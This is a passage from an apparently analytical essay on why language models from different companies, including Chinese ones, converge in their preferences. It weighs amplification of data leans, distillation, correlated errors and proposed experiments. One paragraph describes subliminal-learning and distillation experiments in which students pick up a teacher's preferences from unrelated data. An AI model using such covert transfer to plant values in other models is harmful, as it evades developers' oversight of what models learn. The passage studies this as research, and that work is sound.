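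When most of the training examples matched one group, all three models sided with that group even more often than the examples did on questions that the training data covered in different wording. This could produce tight clusters without much copying. For example, 65% of one company's data might favour one side of an issue, and 80% of another's might favour the same side. If training amplifies both leans, both models may take that side almost every time, and would then look more alike than their training data.

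Models that reasoned before answering exaggerated much less and stayed close to the mixture. The one-letter answers in the 2025 study may therefore make models look more alike than reasoned answers would.

Liu and colleagues then used the trained Llama models as teachers for smaller ones, including Qwen3 1.7B. They report that the students picked up the teachers' preferences from ordinary tasks, with no opinion questions in the data. In the subliminal-learning experiments, by contrast, Qwen failed to pick up OLMo's favorite animals from lists of numbers, perhaps because such lists reveal less of a teacher's attitudes than ordinary tasks do. The result makes it more plausible that Chinese companies' models could acquire some of Claude's values through training on its answers about coding and reasoning. But these teachers had deliberately lopsided opinions, and Claude's preferences may have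 a much weaker effect.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

These experiments show that data can shape values, but they used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether its influence weakens as models become much more capable. Studying that in existing models means separating the effects of capability from those of common origins. Linguists have a similar difficulty, known as Galton's problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that languages can share features because of common ancestry or contact, rather than because each developed them independently. For language models, ancestry corresponds to shared starting weights, and contact to distillation or shared training examples.

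*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how to separate these influences using exam answers. It measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, then estimates how this depends on each model's accuracy and on whether the two share a developer or an architecture. One dataset covers 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and another 71 models from HELM, a Stanford benchmark.

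| Effect on agreement when both models are wrong, in percentage points | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not estimated |

On HELM, accuracy matters much more than company. On Hugging Face, company and architecture each matter slightly more than accuracy. A study of preferences could use the same method with contested choices in place of wrong answers, and add terms for the developer's country and each model's reliability. It would need several Chinese developers at each level of capability, so that a difference in ability couldn't be mistaken for a difference between countries. Pairs that share a model aren't independent, and the analysis would have to allow for that.

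Even a large effect of capability wouldn't prove independent convergence. Convergence on the truth can't explain why accurate models share wrong answers, unless the answer key is wrong. The wrong answers may be plausible enough that models reach them independently, or the models may have learned them from the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) favors shared text as the explanation for a similar result. Four models made very similar mistakes about the features of the world's writing systems, although they differed in which scripts they knew well. Their rates of wrongly attributing each feature correlated at 0.91 on average, close to the limit that noise allows.

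In preferences, the equivalent of a mistake would be a quirk that no good reason supports, such as GPT-5's elevenfold gap between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens". If Kimi showed the same gap, and other arbitrary gaps of similar sizes, it would be hard to believe that both models had reached them by reasoning. Shared quirks like these would be stronger evidence of inheritance than a shared preference for curing cancer.

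Some of this work needs no new data. The answers and fitted utilities from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* are public, with 122,500 answers each from Qwen3, two Llama models, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Researchers could use them to correct the similarities between models for noise and to compare the models separately on money, animals and human lives. But the prompts are all in English, and Qwen3 is the only Chinese model.

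Comparisons in both Chinese and English would also need a check for whether the model is choosing by position. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, which compared answers in Korean and English, excluded DeepSeek because it kept choosing the same position whatever the options were. Such answers are perfectly repeatable but are not evidence of the model's preferences, and a difference between DeepSeek's Chinese and English results might only reflect how often it answered this way in each language.

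Models with public training data would allow a more direct test of inheritance. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) selected OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia because their training data is open and overlaps as little as possible. If such models had the same contested preferences, copies of the same documents couldn't explain it. But all three learned mostly from English text, and different English websites repeat many of the same arguments. None of the three is Chinese, and only OLMo 3 also has open post-training data. Testing copies of OLMo 3 saved during training could show whether its utilities come to resemble other models' gradually during pre-training or suddenly when it is trained as an assistant.

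The most decisive experiment would be to train models from scratch at several sizes, some on Chinese text and some on English text. Using only pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would exclude nearly all chatbot answers. Every model would then be taught to answer questions using the same examples, with no opinions in them. If independent convergence is right, larger Chinese-text and English-text models should agree more about contested outcomes than smaller ones, until they agree almost as much as two models trained on different samples of text in the same language. If inheritance is right, a clear gap should remain at every size. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on preferences, and training the largest models would be very expensive.
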